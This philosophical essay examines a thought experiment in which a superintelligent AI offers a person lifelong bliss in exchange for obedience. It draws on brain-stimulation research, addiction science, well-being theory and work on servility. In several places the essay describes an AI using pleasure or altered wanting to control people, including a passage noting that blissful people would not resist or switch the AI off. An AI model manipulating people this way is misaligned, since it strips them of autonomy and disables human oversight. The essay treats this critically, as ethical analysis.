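# Lifelong Bliss in Exchange for Obedience to a Superintelligence, and What Autonomy Is Worth

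## The offer of lifelong bliss for obedience

The bliss offer is a thought experiment in ethics. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain, including predicting and influencing people, promises a person intense pleasure for the rest of their life in exchange for obedience. Philosophers have long used imaginary machines and drugs to test how much pleasure matters compared with the other things people care about, but in most of these cases the supplier wants nothing in return. Anyone who accepts the offer will feel better than any human ever has, and the question is whether they lose anything by accepting. Defenders of the offer sometimes add that everyone spent years as a child obeying cleverer and stronger people and was not wronged by it.

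### The terms of the bargain

In the simplest version, the AI explains the whole deal to a competent adult named Anna. From tomorrow until she dies, she will feel intense, lasting pleasure. This is different from being satisfied with her life or succeeding at what she tries to do, since people who have achieved everything they set out to achieve sometimes feel flat. In return, Anna does what the AI tells her. There is no fixed list of tasks, and she has no right to refuse an instruction because she disagrees with it. The AI does not lie to her or threaten her, and it keeps its side of the deal. If she says no, her life goes on as before.

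The offer must be honest and Anna must be free to refuse it, because otherwise the case would be about fraud or threats. The AI must also never order anything wicked. In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, a question-and-answer thread on The Philosophy Forum, Pearce imagines a genie who promises millions of years of indescribable happiness to anyone willing to harm a child. Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, would decline because he thinks no amount of pleasure outweighs the abuse of even one child. Most people would presumably decline too, but we can't learn anything about obedience from their refusal, because accepting would wrong someone else. If the AI never orders anything wicked, whatever still seems wrong with the bargain has to be something wrong with it for Anna.

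A superintelligence that can outthink every engineer on Earth has little obvious use for Anna's typing. It might need people for physical work until it has enough robots, but more likely it would just want them not to interfere. The thought experiment works with either motive, though the motive affects how much of her life Anna gives up.

### What it means to hack human motivation

The claim that the AI "hacks" human motivation borrows a word from computing, where hacking means getting a system to do something its owner never intended, usually by exploiting a mechanism the system already has. The AI would exploit the pull of pleasure, which ordinarily draws people to things like food, company or a job done well. It would attach that pull to obedience, so that following any instruction feels the way eating feels to a hungry person.

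The AI could do this mildly or thoroughly. In the mild version, Anna keeps all her old desires, and the AI rewards her with so much bliss that she always has a reason to obey. In the thorough version, the AI changes what she wants until she looks forward to obeying for its own sake and the reward hardly matters.

Bliss alone would not make anyone obedient. Pearce hopes that gene editing will let people wake up in an extremely good mood with their core values and preferences intact, which would leave them no more docile than before. The obedience in the bliss offer has to come from using bliss as a reward or from altering people's minds to make them obey. An argument that a lifelong good mood would be harmless does not show that either of these methods is harmless.

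In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) raises the possibility that sentient AIs could do their own "bliss-hacking", altering their reward systems to live in permanent bliss. Van Belle thinks humans can hack some of their own goals too, though probably less easily because of their biology. In both cases the hacker is also the beneficiary, whereas in the bliss offer the AI uses Anna's bliss as a means to its own purposes.

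One reply is that none of this is new. A participant in the Philosophy Forum thread, TheMadFool, wrote that life already makes people "an offer we can't refuse", because pleasure is part of the deal. Pearce agreed, answering that pleasure and pain are both coercive and that addiction to the brain's own opioids corrupts judgement as insidiously as addiction to heroin. If he is right, people's motivation has always been hacked by natural selection, which favours whatever spreads genes. The comparison is good up to a point, but unlike a superintelligence, natural selection can't make plans for Anna in particular or give her new instructions.

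### Older relatives of the offer

In the ninth book of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus lands on a coast and sends three men to find out who lives there. The inhabitants, the lotus-eaters, mean them no harm and give them some of their sweet fruit. The men who eat it lose all wish to report back or go home. Odysseus drags the weeping men back to the ships and ties them up under the rowing benches. In Homer's story, as in the bliss offer, a pleasure displaces a person's earlier purposes so thoroughly that the person resents being rescued. But the story has no bargain, because the lotus-eaters want nothing in return and only Odysseus gives orders. Pearce mentions the lotus-eaters in passing as an image of serene bliss without desire. That prospect does not appal him, but he thinks a future that combines bliss with very strong motivation is more realistic.

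Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) comes closer. Its World State grows people in bottles, sorts them into castes and conditions them to like their assigned work. It also hands out soma, a drug that gives pleasure and relief from worry without a hangover. When a crowd of workers riots over their soma ration, the police calm them by spraying soma vapour into the air. The state uses pleasure to rule, but hardly anyone in the novel gets to accept or decline the arrangement as an adult, because the conditioning starts before birth. The rulers are also human, and each dose of soma wears off. Pearce considers soma the classic fictional example of how people could abuse even an "ideal" pleasure drug, and the pitfalls of drug abuse are one reason he would rather raise people's baseline mood genetically.

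The best-known modern relative of this offer is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users any experiences they like, with no master to obey. Pearce also envisions lifelong bliss without a master. He expects it to come from biotechnology, and he is sceptical that software will ever improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

Writers on AI have also compared life under a kindly machine to life as a pet. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, asked about humanity's future with computers, replied that if we are lucky they might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, takes the remark seriously and argues that people should not want to be the pets of even a friendly superintelligence. A dog gets comfort and gives obedience, which is roughly Anna's deal, except that the dog is never asked whether it accepts.

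### Details that change the verdict

People who disagree about the bliss offer are often picturing different offers. Several details matter, and changing just one can turn a fairly attractive bargain into a horrible one.

It matters whether the AI makes an offer to adults or sets up a condition that people are born into. Anna has forty years of ordinary life to compare with what the AI proposes. A child raised in bliss and obedience has nothing to compare it with and never agreed to anything. But no child consents to its temperament, blissful or otherwise. Pearce calls these default settings perhaps the thorniest consent issue in his own programme. He asks whether, once suffering becomes optional, parents may still have children the old way, prone to pain and misery, and whether those children must wait until they are eighteen for a cure. His questions are a fair challenge to anyone who treats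 the present human condition as the neutral starting point, but they give less support to making children obedient. A girl born cheerful can still grow up and decide to quit her job, which a girl made obedient from birth can do only if the AI tells her to.

It also matters how the AI gets Anna to accept. If it describes the deal and waits for an answer, she can use her own judgement, though that may not protect her much against a speaker who can predict her reaction to each sentence. If it alters her brain so that she wants to accept, her judgement plays no part. Some methods are hard to classify. Suppose the AI gives Anna a free week of bliss before she decides. She would learn what she needs to know about the offer, but the experience may also leave her unable to turn it down. Philosophers have several theories of when a desire counts as a person's own, and they disagree about cases like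 this.

Pearce finds it strange that so many critics suspect someone of plotting to impose happiness on them, and he says nobody is credibly going to force them to be happy. That seems a reasonable reply to critics of his own proposals, but it isn't reassuring here, where someone has both a motive to make people blissful and very powerful means of doing it.

Lifelong bliss could be constant, or it could vary. Pearce puts the present human range of feeling on a scale from −10 to +10, with most people's usual mood near 0, and imagines descendants who live between +70 and +100. Their lives would always be pleasant, but their feelings would still vary, so they could keep guiding action. He calls this "gradients of bliss". He does not want constant euphoria, partly because it would not survive evolution, since "wireheads", people who stimulate their own reward circuits directly, have no interest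 in raising children.

Another participant, counterpunch, cited the colonists in the film *Serenity* (2005), who, as counterpunch described them, had unending bliss forced on them and just lay down and died. Pearce replied that the colonists are no model for a life of gradients of bliss, because temperamentally very happy people tend to love life ardently. As an example, he said that he plays chess against a program that always beats him, and that he badly wants to win every game but does not suffer when he loses.

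An AI that uses bliss to get things done has a practical reason to make the amount depend on obedience. If Anna feels +100 whatever she does, her feelings give her no reason to obey, or to do anything else. If she feels +100 when she obeys and +70 when she does not, they give her a reason to obey. Yet +70 is far better than the best moment of anyone's life so far, and it is hard to say whether letting Anna drop from +100 to +70 is punishing her or just rewarding her slightly less. The offer is much worse if disobedience takes her back to zero, because ordinary life might be unbearable after years at the top of the scale.

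How much the AI asks of Anna also matters. It might have her spend her days nursing the sick or sorting gravel. Or it might never give her an order, so that her days look just like a free woman's except that she would obey if it did. Real labour takes time, and the servant may never notice what the work has displaced. Conitzer tells a story, meant as an analogy for AI systems that serve humans, in which humans devote themselves to the interests of ants. The humans never develop science, or presumably much else that we value, though they need not be unhappy.

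The last question is whether Anna can leave. She may be able to cancel whenever she likes, or never. It is harder to judge the case where she is free to cancel but bliss ensures that she never wants to. A designer could build in a pause, say one month in twelve without bliss, during which she decides whether to go on. Pearce makes a similar point about replacing pain with smart prostheses, writing that a manual override is presumably desirable so that nobody feels they have permanently lost control of their body. A month off might not help Anna, though, because she would spend it missing the bliss.

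### Three questions

The offer of bliss raises three questions that are easy to confuse. Could pleasure control a person's motivation in the way the story requires? If it could, would the person be obeying willingly? And would the resulting life be good for them?

The answers can differ from one another, depending on the details of Anna's case. Suppose the technique works perfectly, and she has obeyed with delight for ten years. She agreed at the end of a free week of bliss, when, like an addict, she could no longer refuse. The AI then sent her to work in a children's hospital, where she has friends and is very good at her job. In this version, pleasure did take hold of her and her agreement was doubtful at best, but her life looks rather good, and better than the one she had before.

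Now suppose there was no free week. Anna thought about the offer for a year, took advice, understood the terms and said yes, and the AI put her to work sorting gravel. Her agreement is about as well considered as an agreement can be, but whether her life is good is now open to dispute. Or suppose she agreed just as carefully, but the bliss wore off after a month as her brain adjusted to it. Then the AI could not keep its promise, however willing she was.

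Evidence about one question therefore rarely settles another. Showing that permanent bliss is possible, as a neuroscientist might, would not show that anyone should accept it. If a philosopher proved that Anna's consent was worthless, they would still have to explain what, if anything, is missing from her happy life at the hospital.

### Well-being, value and autonomy

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how good a life is for the person living it, as distinct from how useful or admirable it is. The three main theories of well-being give different accounts of what Anna would gain.

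According to hedonism about well-being, only pleasure makes a life go well for the person living it and only pain makes it go badly. Two women might feel exactly the same all their lives, though one has a loving husband and the other has a husband who despises her and hides it perfectly. A hedonist has to say that they are equally well off. If hedonism is right, accepting the bliss offer seems to make a person better off, provided the bliss is real and lasts.

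Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. A mountaineer who reaches the summit cold, sick and frightened has gained something, because she wanted to reach it. This view makes the bliss offer hard to judge because it is unclear which desires count. Anna wants to run her own life before accepting, but afterwards she may want only to obey. Muehlhauser and Helm, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also conclude from their survey of moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics that human values are complex and hard to specify. If so, Anna probably now wants many things besides feeling wonderful.

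Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The lists vary, but they usually include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure. A man might spend his whole life contented in a comfortable locked house, knowing nothing of the world outside and never wishing to see it. An objective-list theorist can say that he has missed out, and can say the same of Anna among the gravel.

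The dispute also depends on the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic value. Something has instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to, as money or a trip to the dentist is. It has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, and pleasure is the standard example. Many things plausibly have both. Knowledge, for example, helps people get what they want, and many people think it is worth having even when it has no use.

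Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. Suppose two students enrol in medical school, one because she has thought about what she wants to do, the other because her father decided it when she was six and she has never questioned it. They attend the same lectures, but only the first is acting autonomously. The bliss offer requires Anna to be subservient, which is more or less the opposite of being autonomous. Subservience is a standing disposition to put another's will above one's own judgement and interests.

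If autonomy has only instrumental value, it is presumably valuable mainly because people tend to know their own interests best. A superintelligence might know Anna's interests far better than she does, in which case she would have little reason to keep her autonomy. If autonomy has intrinsic value, she loses something however wisely the AI directs her, and the question is how much bliss would make up for that loss. She might also accept the offer autonomously, after long thought and for good reasons of her own, but then have very few chances to act autonomously again.

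## Whether pleasure can take control of motivation

The AI in the bliss offer offers Anna pleasure in exchange for obedience, so the bargain works only if pleasure can get a person to do almost anything, and keep doing so for decades. Scientists have studied this since the 1950s, when they found that a weak electric current in certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. Rats will work, endure pain and go hungry for it. The experiments don't prove that a wire in the right place could enslave anyone, although people often cite them as proof of this. One limitation is that a rat can't tell anyone whether it enjoys the current.

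### Rats that work for a current

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and put each rat in a box with a large lever. For three hours, every press sent a brief current into the rat's brain, and then for half an hour pressing did nothing. The experimenters divided the time into thirty-second intervals and counted how many contained at least one press. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus, pressed much more while the current was on, presumably because it was rewarding. At other sites rats did everything they could to avoid the current, and at many it made no difference. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, Olds and Milner thought that this reward possibly controlled an animal more completely than any other used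 in experiments.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, measured how often rats stepped on a pedal to stimulate their own brains. When the pedal delivered no current, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour just by moving around the box, and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered a rewarding current, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour. It often reached 5,000 with the electrode in the back of the hypothalamus, and the highest rates, around 7,000, came from an electrode further back. These rats learned what the pedal did within a minute or two.

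To check whether the rats were pressing by reflex, with each pulse setting off the next press, Olds moved the pedal to the end of a maze. On the first run of the first day, his rats took over 100 seconds on average to reach it. On the first run of the next three days, they took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. A rat on its first run of the day had received no current since the day before, so it seems to have been heading for something it remembered. Olds also made rats cross a grid that gave their feet stronger and stronger shocks to get to the current. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain to reach the current than rats that had gone a day without food did to reach a meal.

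In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats one short session a day in which to press a bar for food. When a second bar offered electrical brain stimulation during the same session, some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus neglected the food bar so badly that they began to starve. The experiment is one source of the popular story about rats that die of pleasure, but a rat that spent its session on stimulation lost a whole day's food. If food had been available all day, the rat could have eaten after the session.

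In these experiments the rat decides when the current flows, whereas in the bliss offer the AI decides. *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (Talwar, Xu and Hawley, 2002) describes an experiment much closer to the offer. The team fitted five rats with electrodes and small electronic backpacks. One electrode site was a region that processes signals from the whiskers, so an operator at a laptop could make a rat feel a touch on its left or right side. The other was the medial forebrain bundle, a group of nerve fibres where stimulation is strongly rewarding. If the rat turned towards the touch, the operator rewarded it by stimulating this bundle. Talwar told Science News, in *Rescue Rat*, that the rats learned this in five or ten minutes.

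The operators then steered the rats up steps, off ledges, over broken concrete and up a tree. They could do this from up to 500 metres away (Genome Biology, 2002). They also sent rats into brightly lit open spaces, which rats instinctively avoid (Scientific American, *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control*). Robin Murphy, an engineer who builds search-and-rescue robots, doubted that the rewards would keep a rat on task amid the distractions of a real disaster. Still, a person at a keyboard had used pleasure, or something that works like it, to get an animal to enter places it would normally avoid.

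Anna would be easier to steer than a rat in at least one way, because she understands sentences and can remember an instruction for weeks. Talwar's team had to direct their rats one turn at a time, since they couldn't tell a rat to look for survivors under the far wall. The AI could simply tell Anna what to do, and would need electrodes only to reward her for doing it. But Anna can also think about what is happening to her and decide that she dislikes it, and we can't learn from rats how much that would help her resist.

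### Electrodes in patients

Most of the human evidence comes from people whose doctors implanted electrodes to treat something else. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She controlled it with a dial and soon found that it also gave her erotic sensations. These were strongest when she ran it continuously at three-quarters of full power and added short bursts at the maximum.

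At her worst she did this all day. She neglected her family and stopped washing, and the finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She carried on even though the stimulation sometimes disturbed her heartbeat, and she often tampered with the device to increase the stimulation. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report, which says that at times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

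This is probably the best human evidence that stimulation can take over someone's life, but a single case can't show how many people would react the same way. It is also discouraging for an AI that needs workers, since the woman became almost completely inactive. However, nobody was using the current to get her to do anything, and she could have as much as she liked without getting out of her chair.

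Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins (2012), in *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, discussed a less dramatic case that is closer to Anna's. A patient with an electrode in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, asked his doctor to turn up the stimulation to make him happier. He could not adjust it himself, and his request was a reasonable response to learning that a better mood was available. Synofzik and his co-authors found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier than normal, but they thought that the risks and costs were too high for now and the benefits too uncertain. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* raises the question of whether the doctor or the patient should set the level in such cases. A doctor in this position has nothing to gain from the patient's obedience, but an AI with the same control could demand anything it wanted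 in return for the stimulation.

Other patients have briefly experienced something similar. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* draws on interviews with 18 people treated with implanted electrodes. Seven of them had short periods of unusually high spirits after a change of settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, although two also found it a bit too much. These episodes fell short of the bliss in the offer, but they suggest that many ordinary people would be interested in it.

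### Wanting and liking

Many neuroscientists now doubt that an animal working hard for something must be enjoying it, because they think one brain process draws an animal towards a reward and another produces the pleasure of having it. Enjoyment was the natural explanation when the rat experiments began. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) still credits Olds and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain", and Talwar thought that his rats were feeling "bursts of transcendental happiness".

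Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, call the two processes "wanting" and "liking". Someone who keeps eating crisps after they stop tasting good still wants them but no longer likes them much. Robinson and Berridge used this distinction to explain addiction in 1993, and *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews how the theory has held up. They argue that dopamine systems in the middle of the brain produce the wanting but not the liking. In some people, repeated drug use makes those systems more and more sensitive for a long time. The pull of the drug grows but the pleasure of taking it does not, so an addict can crave a drug more than ever after it has stopped being very enjoyable.

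Researchers can judge whether a rat likes a taste by watching its face, because rodents make recognisable expressions when they taste something sweet. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* explains that stimulating small "hotspots" in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring ventral pallidum can change how much a rat appears to like sweetness, while stimulating other spots changes how much it wants a reward. Berridge and Robinson, quoted in *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, describe the wanting systems as "large and robust" and the liking systems as smaller and fragile.

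Some human evidence also supports the split. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave volunteers naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors, and scanned their brains while they waited for rewards and then received them. Naloxone made erotic pictures less pleasant and had a smaller effect on symbols of money. It also reduced activity in reward regions when the picture appeared, but not while the volunteers waited for it. That is roughly what one would expect if opioids have more to do with enjoying a reward than with looking forward to it.

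The distinction also helps explain an odd result of Olds's. At several sites where rats worked hard for the current, it also made them eat more, in one case by nearly 50 per cent. This was puzzling because psychologists at the time generally thought that a reward was whatever reduced a drive, and the current seemed to make the rats hungrier. It is less puzzling if the current increases wanting. A rat in that state wants the food in front of it and more of whatever has just happened to it, but may not be feeling much pleasure.

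This matters for the bliss offer because an AI could get Anna's obedience by driving only her wanting, without making her happy. She would hurry to carry out each instruction and would look to others like a woman who loved her work, but to her it might feel like forty years of needing a cigarette. Wanting also looks easier to produce than pleasure, if its circuits really are larger and sturdier, so an AI that cared only about results might never provide the pleasure.

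Anna's AI has promised not to cheat, so it would have to supply liking as well as wanting. But the liking would be her reward for working, and the wanting may be what makes her get up and work. Berridge and Robinson also distinguish the "wanting" that reward cues trigger from wanting in the everyday sense, when a person can say what she wants and why. The two can conflict. Portenoy's patient, who begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, presumably wanted to stop in the everyday sense, but that did not keep her off it for long.

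### Whether the bliss would wear off

After a change for better or worse, a person's mood tends to drift back towards its usual level. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, or the hedonic treadmill. Someone who moves into a beautiful house is delighted for a while, but a year later mostly notices its faults. Pearce cites a survey in which a large share of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, reported being happy.

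The AI has promised Anna bliss for life, so adaptation is a serious problem. If each dose did a little less than the one before, the AI would have to keep raising the dose, and brains presumably have limits. Stimulating the reward system directly, without relying on pleasant events, might avoid this problem. In *David Pearce on What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher* (2022), Pearce tells the philosopher Clifford Sosis that as a teenager he was excited to learn that rats do not build up a tolerance to self-stimulation, and concluded that everyone could be happy all the time. He was disappointed that nobody shared his enthusiasm.

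Olds's results support the young Pearce up to a point. Rats that had an hour with the pedal each day usually kept pressing it at the same rate for as long as he tested them. One did so every day for eight months, a good part of a laboratory rat's life. When Olds left the current available for 48 hours, a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

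The effect depends on the electrode's site, however. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain seemed to get enough. One of them pressed about 1,000 times a day, whether stimulation was available for one hour or all day. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found that monkeys stimulated themselves less at some sites after eating their fill. At those sites, the current seems to activate the ordinary reward of food, which fades as hunger does.

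A bigger problem with using lever presses as evidence of lasting bliss is that a steady rate of pressing may show only that the animal still wants the current. If a man smokes twenty cigarettes a day for thirty years, hardly anyone would infer that the last cigarette was as good as the first.

The evidence in people is mixed. The high spirits that the obsessive-compulsive patients described lasted about two days. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* reports a trial of stimulation in the nucleus accumbens in which the symptoms of five of eleven severely depressed patients had fallen by half after a year. That is a lasting benefit, but it is relief from misery rather than bliss. In an earlier and smaller trial, patients' scores on items such as "inability to feel" did not improve significantly. Portenoy's patient felt great pleasure at first, but in the two years before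 the case report, her compulsive use came with frequent attacks of anxiety and a sense of being detached from herself.

Pearce's mature answer is to keep the hedonic treadmill but raise the set-point. If mood always drifts back to this partly genetic level, people would then drift back to a higher one. Some people already seem to have a high set-point. Pearce calls them "hyperthymic", meaning unusually cheerful by temperament without being manic. They show that a high set-point is possible within the human range, but not that anyone can give one to a person who lacks it, or raise it as far above that range as the offer requires. Pearce mostly discusses choosing or editing the genes of future children, which would not help Anna, who is already forty. He also admits that neuroscientists have not yet identified the molecular basis of pure bliss. A superintelligence might do better, but the evidence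 so far gives no reason to assume that it would find lasting bliss easy to produce.

### Why constant bliss gives no reason to obey

Even if the AI solves all of these problems and can hold Anna at any level of pleasure for any length of time, it still has to turn that pleasure into obedience. The most generous version of the offer is the least effective at this.

Suppose the AI orders Anna to sort gravel all afternoon. Let *g* be how much better she will feel if the AI rewards her for obeying than if she refuses, and let *c* be how unpleasant the sorting is. As far as her feelings go, she has a reason to obey when *g* is greater than *c*. Her overall level of happiness does not affect this comparison. An AI that could only lift her mood by five points after a good day's work would give her a stronger incentive to obey than one that made her ecstatic for life whatever she did, because in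 the second case *g* is zero.

Constant bliss would also make *c* zero, since nothing is unpleasant to someone whose pleasure never dips. Anna's feelings would then give her no reason to refuse either. She would be as happy sorting gravel as lying in bed, so she would have to choose between them on some other basis. Her promise to obey, and perhaps gratitude, might be enough, since some people keep their promises even when it makes no difference to how they feel. But the AI would then be relying on Anna's conscience, which it did not need to hack and which might lead her to object to some of its orders.

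People in constant bliss feel no reason to work, but this may not matter to an AI that only wants people out of its way. They also feel no reason to organise, protest or switch anything off, so a design that fails to produce servants can still work very well at keeping people from interfering.

If the AI does want work, it can make the bliss depend on obedience. Talwar's rats began each turn with nothing and gained a burst of reward by going the right way. Anna's agreement already gives her constant bliss, so the AI can influence her only by threatening to take it away. Whether that threat is coercive is a matter for the discussion of consent, but it also raises a psychological problem. If Anna dreads losing her bliss, she is no longer in bliss, because dread is unpleasant. If she can't feel dread, it is less clear that the prospect of losing her bliss will move her.

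This problem is smaller than it looks, because people can act to avoid a loss without dreading it. A woman may leave a good party early to catch the last train because she expects walking home to be worse, without being in anguish about it. Similarly, the AI only needs Anna to expect that refusing will feel somewhat worse than obeying, even if refusing would not feel bad.

If wanting can be separated from liking, the AI could also hold her pleasure constant and control her wanting directly, so that she felt a strong pull towards whatever it told her to do. She would then have constant bliss and constant motivation without any threat. Nobody knows whether wanting and liking can be separated that cleanly in a human being for years. If they can, the bliss has no part in making her obey, and she would work just as much if the AI took it away.

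### Whether gradients of bliss solve the problem

Pearce, who has no interest in making anyone obedient, was at first enthusiastic about wireheading but later decided that any workable form of permanent happiness must keep feelings sensitive to information. He now says that the classic experiments stimulated desire more than pleasure, and he would recommend wireheading only for pain and depression that nothing else relieves. He instead proposes gradients of bliss, in which feelings vary but never drop to neutral.

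He argues that the difference between feeling better and feeling worse guides behaviour, wherever on the scale the two feelings lie. Similarly, a thermostat works as well between 25 and 30 degrees as between 5 and 10 (the comparison is not his). He observes that the happiest people without mania tend to have more desires than others, while many depressed people have fewer. One would expect the opposite if discontent were what motivates people. Happiness and drive also depend on partly different brain chemistry, for which he cites Berridge's work.

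In *Serenity*, the supposed counterexample, the government puts a chemical into the colonists' air to make them less aggressive. The effect is so strong that most of them stop working, talking and finally eating. They seem more like people who have stopped wanting anything than people with too much pleasure, and Pearce's example of happy, energetic people is a fair reply. He adds that medicine may eventually be able to adjust how readily people give up, and could give them "fanatical willpower" if they wanted it.

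He does not claim that every kind of bliss is safe in this respect. The serene kind, without desire, reminds him of the lotus-eaters. He also calls life based entirely on gradients of bliss a leap into the unknown if people do it badly, and says that his talk of superhuman levels is speculation.

Cheerful people still feel pain when they burn their fingers and grieve when their parents die, so they show that a person can function well with a high average mood, but not that anyone can function with no bad feelings. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whom Pearce often mentions, is a closer case because a rare genetic condition means she feels almost no pain or anxiety. She has had a career and a family, and she is by all accounts very happy. But she has also burned herself on the oven and noticed only when she smelled the burn. A milder signal might replace pain, but it would have to be strong enough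 to make her take her hand off the oven in time.

Gradients solve the design problem for the bliss offer. If Anna's mood falls from +100 towards +70 when she refuses an order, she always feels wonderful and still has a reason to obey. This is psychologically the most believable version of the bargain.

It would also change what her feelings are for. In Pearce's scheme, the dips carry information about a person's own life, such as a bad move at chess or a friend who has gone quiet. The AI needs some of them to carry information about its instructions. Anna's range is thirty points wide. If obedience accounts for twenty-five of them, everything else in her life has to share the other five, and a quarrel with her sister will hardly bother her compared with leaving a pile of gravel unsorted. If the AI takes only five points, she keeps most of her emotional life, but she may decide that an afternoon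 with her sister is worth disobeying and dropping five points. The more obedient the AI makes Anna, the less her feelings can respond to her own affairs.

### Influence without electrodes

An AI may not need to touch anyone's brain to influence what they do. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This makes it harder to be confident that Anna could safely listen to a superintelligence describe its offer. But someone who donates to a charity after one conversation has acted once, for a reason they were given, and can refuse the next request. Persuasion of this kind may get Anna to sign, but these results do not show that anyone could keep her obedient for forty years.

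Trials of emotional dependence on chatbots come closer to the mechanism in the offer, though the effects are much weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it, so their loneliness may have come first. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reported trials with 3,532 people that varied how strongly the chatbot behaved like someone looking for a friend. Over a month, people enjoyed the friendlier versions less and less, yet they grew more attached and more inclined to seek out AI company in future. Wanting had begun to separate from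 liking without drugs or electrodes. But the chatbots gave nobody anything like bliss, and they asked for nothing in return except more conversation, which participants could end at any time.

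## Subservience, dependence and domination

However the AI gets Anna to obey, she ends up subservient, putting its will above her own. Many people find this degrading even if she enjoys every minute. Some of them may really be objecting, for example, to how much she depends on the AI or how much power it has over her. These are different from subservience, since people often need others, work for them, take their advice or live under their power without being subservient.

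### Relying on others without being subservient

A man with kidney failure spends three mornings a week on a dialysis machine. He depends on the nurses who run it to stay alive. But he decides for himself where to live and how to vote, and he tells the nurses when he thinks they are wrong.

In paid service, a cleaner scrubs a bath she thinks is already clean enough, because the client wants it done and is paying. The client has no say in whom she marries, and she can find another client if he becomes unbearable.

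A woman with a chest infection takes the antibiotic her doctor prescribes, though she knows nothing about antibiotics. She defers to him because she wants to get better and thinks he is more likely to be right than she is, but she would refuse if he told her to paint his fence.

A landlord who can evict a tenant at a week's notice dominates her even if he has never evicted anyone, because nobody checks his power over her home. She may try to please him, for example by laughing harder at his jokes than she otherwise would.

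None of these people is subservient. A forty-year-old man who lets his older brother choose his job, his flat and his friends is subservient if he obeys even when he thinks his brother is making a mistake and expects to suffer for it. He need not be dependent or dominated, since he may earn his own living and his brother may have no way to punish him for refusing.

The bliss offer requires subservience by definition. Anna would also depend on the AI for her bliss, and an AI that can outthink everyone on Earth would dominate her. The bargain resembles paid service, since she gets something for her obedience, but a client can't order his cleaner to move to another country, as the AI could order Anna to. She defers to an expert only when the AI's orders serve her own aims. She would be sensible to obey if it told her to have a lump examined, for example, but it isn't advising her if it tells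 her to sort gravel.

### The contented wife

The American philosopher Thomas Hill suspects that servility is as much a vice as arrogance. He begins *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973) by asking what right anyone else has to complain if servile people sacrifice only their own interests. One of his examples is a wife devoted to serving her husband. She wears the clothes he likes, invites the guests he likes and moves to a new city for his career. She seldom forms tastes or ambitions of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy and proud of how well she serves him.

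Hill objects to the deferential wife's mistake about her own standing, not to how much she does. Another wife might do the same things out of love, or because her husband gives way to her on other matters, without being servile. The deferential wife has the same basic rights as her husband, including a right to have her wishes count in decisions about their life together. But unlike a man who lets a stranger go ahead of him in a queue, she doesn't think she is giving up anything that was hers. In a later essay, *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill says that people can fail to appreciate their standing because they are unaware of it or because they value it less than they should.

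She can be happy and still be mistaken, just as a man can enjoy his job without knowing that his employer underpays him. Hill draws on Kant to explain why the mistake matters morally. Anyone who respects morality must respect the equal rights it gives everyone, including her own.

Anna need not make this mistake when she accepts. She can know that she is nobody's inferior and still trade her independence for bliss. The AI is much cleverer than she is, but that makes no difference to Hill's argument, which is about equal rights and would apply equally to a wife whose husband was a genius. It is harder to say whether trading her independence for pleasure shows that Anna values her status too little, and Hill's argument can't settle this without an account of how much that status is worth. He has a clearer case against the thorough version of the offer, in which the AI changes what Anna wants.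 After ten years of that, she may think of her own wishes much as the deferential wife thinks of hers.

The philosopher Andrea Westlund argues that deferential people can be autonomous if they are willing to answer for their deference. In her dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), she describes responsibility for self as a disposition to hold oneself answerable to others. In a later paper, quoted by Jackson (2018) in *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis*, she requires people to be answerable to "external critical perspectives". She does not require them to act from a hidden real self, an idea that she says in her *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* never strongly tempted her.

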